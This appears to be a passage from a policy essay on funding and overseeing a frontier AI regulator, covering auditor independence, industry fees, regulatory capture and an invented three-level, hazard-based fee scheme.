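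An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that changing who pays auditors can help. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each mattered.

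AI auditors are harder to assign at random because few people have the skills. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created after Enron. A regulator could go further by choosing each developer's auditors and paying them from a fee on the whole industry.

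### Fees that grow with the hazard

A regulator whose budget depends on yearly votes can fall behind a fast-growing industry, as CAISI did. Many regulators instead charge fees to the companies they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget this way, and fees provide almost half of the Food and Drug Administration's.

A small fee on frontier developers' computing spending could pay for a large AI regulator. If they together spent $100 billion a year, a fee of 0.1 per cent would raise $100 million, about what Representative Obernolte thinks CAISI's work requires. If that spending doubled, the regulator's budget would double without another vote.

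A regulator funded by fees can come to depend on the companies it oversees. The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American bank regulator, was funded by fees from lenders, which could switch regulators by changing their legal form. One lender, Washington Mutual, provided between 12 and 15 per cent of its revenue. The office repeatedly found serious problems there but did little about them, and in 2008 Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history. Congress later abolished the office. An AI regulator with ten fee payers could be just as dependent, so developers shouldn't be able to switch regulators, or to stop paying fees by objecting to an inspection.

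Fees can also give companies influence over how a regulator spends its money. The Food and Drug Administration's drug fees expire every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with the industry over targets such as review times. Permanent fees would give companies fewer chances to bargain.

A fee should also depend on some estimate of the hazard, because spending on computing isn't the same as risk. American deposit insurance shows why that estimate should be of future harm. From 1996 to 2006 most banks paid nothing into the fund that protects savers, because few banks had failed and the fund was full. By the end of 2009 the fund was $20.9 billion in deficit. An AI fee based on past accidents would likewise raise the least money just before it was needed.

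### A worked scheme

The table shows an invented American scheme that combines several of these features. Each year, a panel of nine specialists estimates how many deaths frontier AI would cause in an average year without the scheme's duties. The median estimate sets the level, so one member with extreme views can't change it much.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated deaths a year without the duties | Under 100 | 100 to 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
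| Duties | Notice of training runs, reports of near misses | Also a safety case before release | Also approval before training and release |
| Inspection | One audit a year | An audit of each new model, including internal ones | Inspectors based at each developer |
| Fee on $100 billion of computing | 0.1 per cent, or $100 million | 0.2 per cent, or $200 million | 0.4 per cent, or $400 million |

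Suppose the panel's first estimate is 50 deaths, which puts the industry at Level 1. The next spring, inspectors can't rule out that a new model matches a team of expert virologists. The specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of engineered disease thought such a model would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. If the panel agrees, the industry moves to Level 3 within 30 days. Developers then need permission to train or release new models, inspectors move into their offices, and the regulator's budget rises from $100 million to $400 million.

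The same specialists thought that screening DNA orders and putting safeguards on models would prevent at least 1,100 of those deaths, a benefit worth about $15.6 billion. Leaving aside what the duties cost developers, the extra $300 million is therefore well spent if it prevents about 2 per cent of that number. The fee sets the most the regulator can spend. The regulator has to show what the extra money would achieve before spending it, and it returns whatever it can't justify. Otherwise it could spend a large budget on a frightening hazard with no known remedy without making anyone safer.

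The panel estimates how many deaths there would be without the duties in place. If it estimated deaths with them in place, an industry whose safeguards worked would drop back to Level 1 and lose the protection that had kept it safe. The level should fall only if something else reduces the danger. For example, if a separate law made every DNA supplier screen its orders and the estimate fell to 200 deaths, the industry would move to Level 2 and the budget would fall to $200 million.

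Developers could try to keep the level of oversight down by hiding a model's abilities, recording computing under another heading or training abroad. Inspectors would need access to training records and protected reports from employees, and the duties would have to cover any model sold in the United States, wherever it was trained. The regulator could be tempted to exaggerate the risk, since a higher estimate would bring it more money and staff, so it shouldn't appoint the panel that makes the estimate. Panel members would publish their individual estimates, along with shorter-term forecasts that outsiders could check. The median could still be biased if the members all feared AI or all worked with developers.

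Politicians have simpler ways to block the scheme. A president who disliked the panel's estimates could leave its seats empty, so the law should keep the existing level in force until the panel issues a new estimate. Congress could let the regulator collect the fee but forbid it to spend the money, unless the law gave the regulator permanent authority to spend it. Congress could also raise the thresholds, as it did for banks.

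The pressure would be greatest when the industry was about to enter Level 3, because a delayed model could cost its developer billions of dollars. Congress had a similar problem closing military bases, because few members would support closures in their own districts. It set up an independent commission whose list of closures took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. Five rounds shut more than 350 sites. A move to Level 3 could work the same way, so that developers would have to win a vote to stop it, rather than just keep a vote from happening. But Congress authorised the rounds only for limited periods, and it has refused to approve another since 2005.
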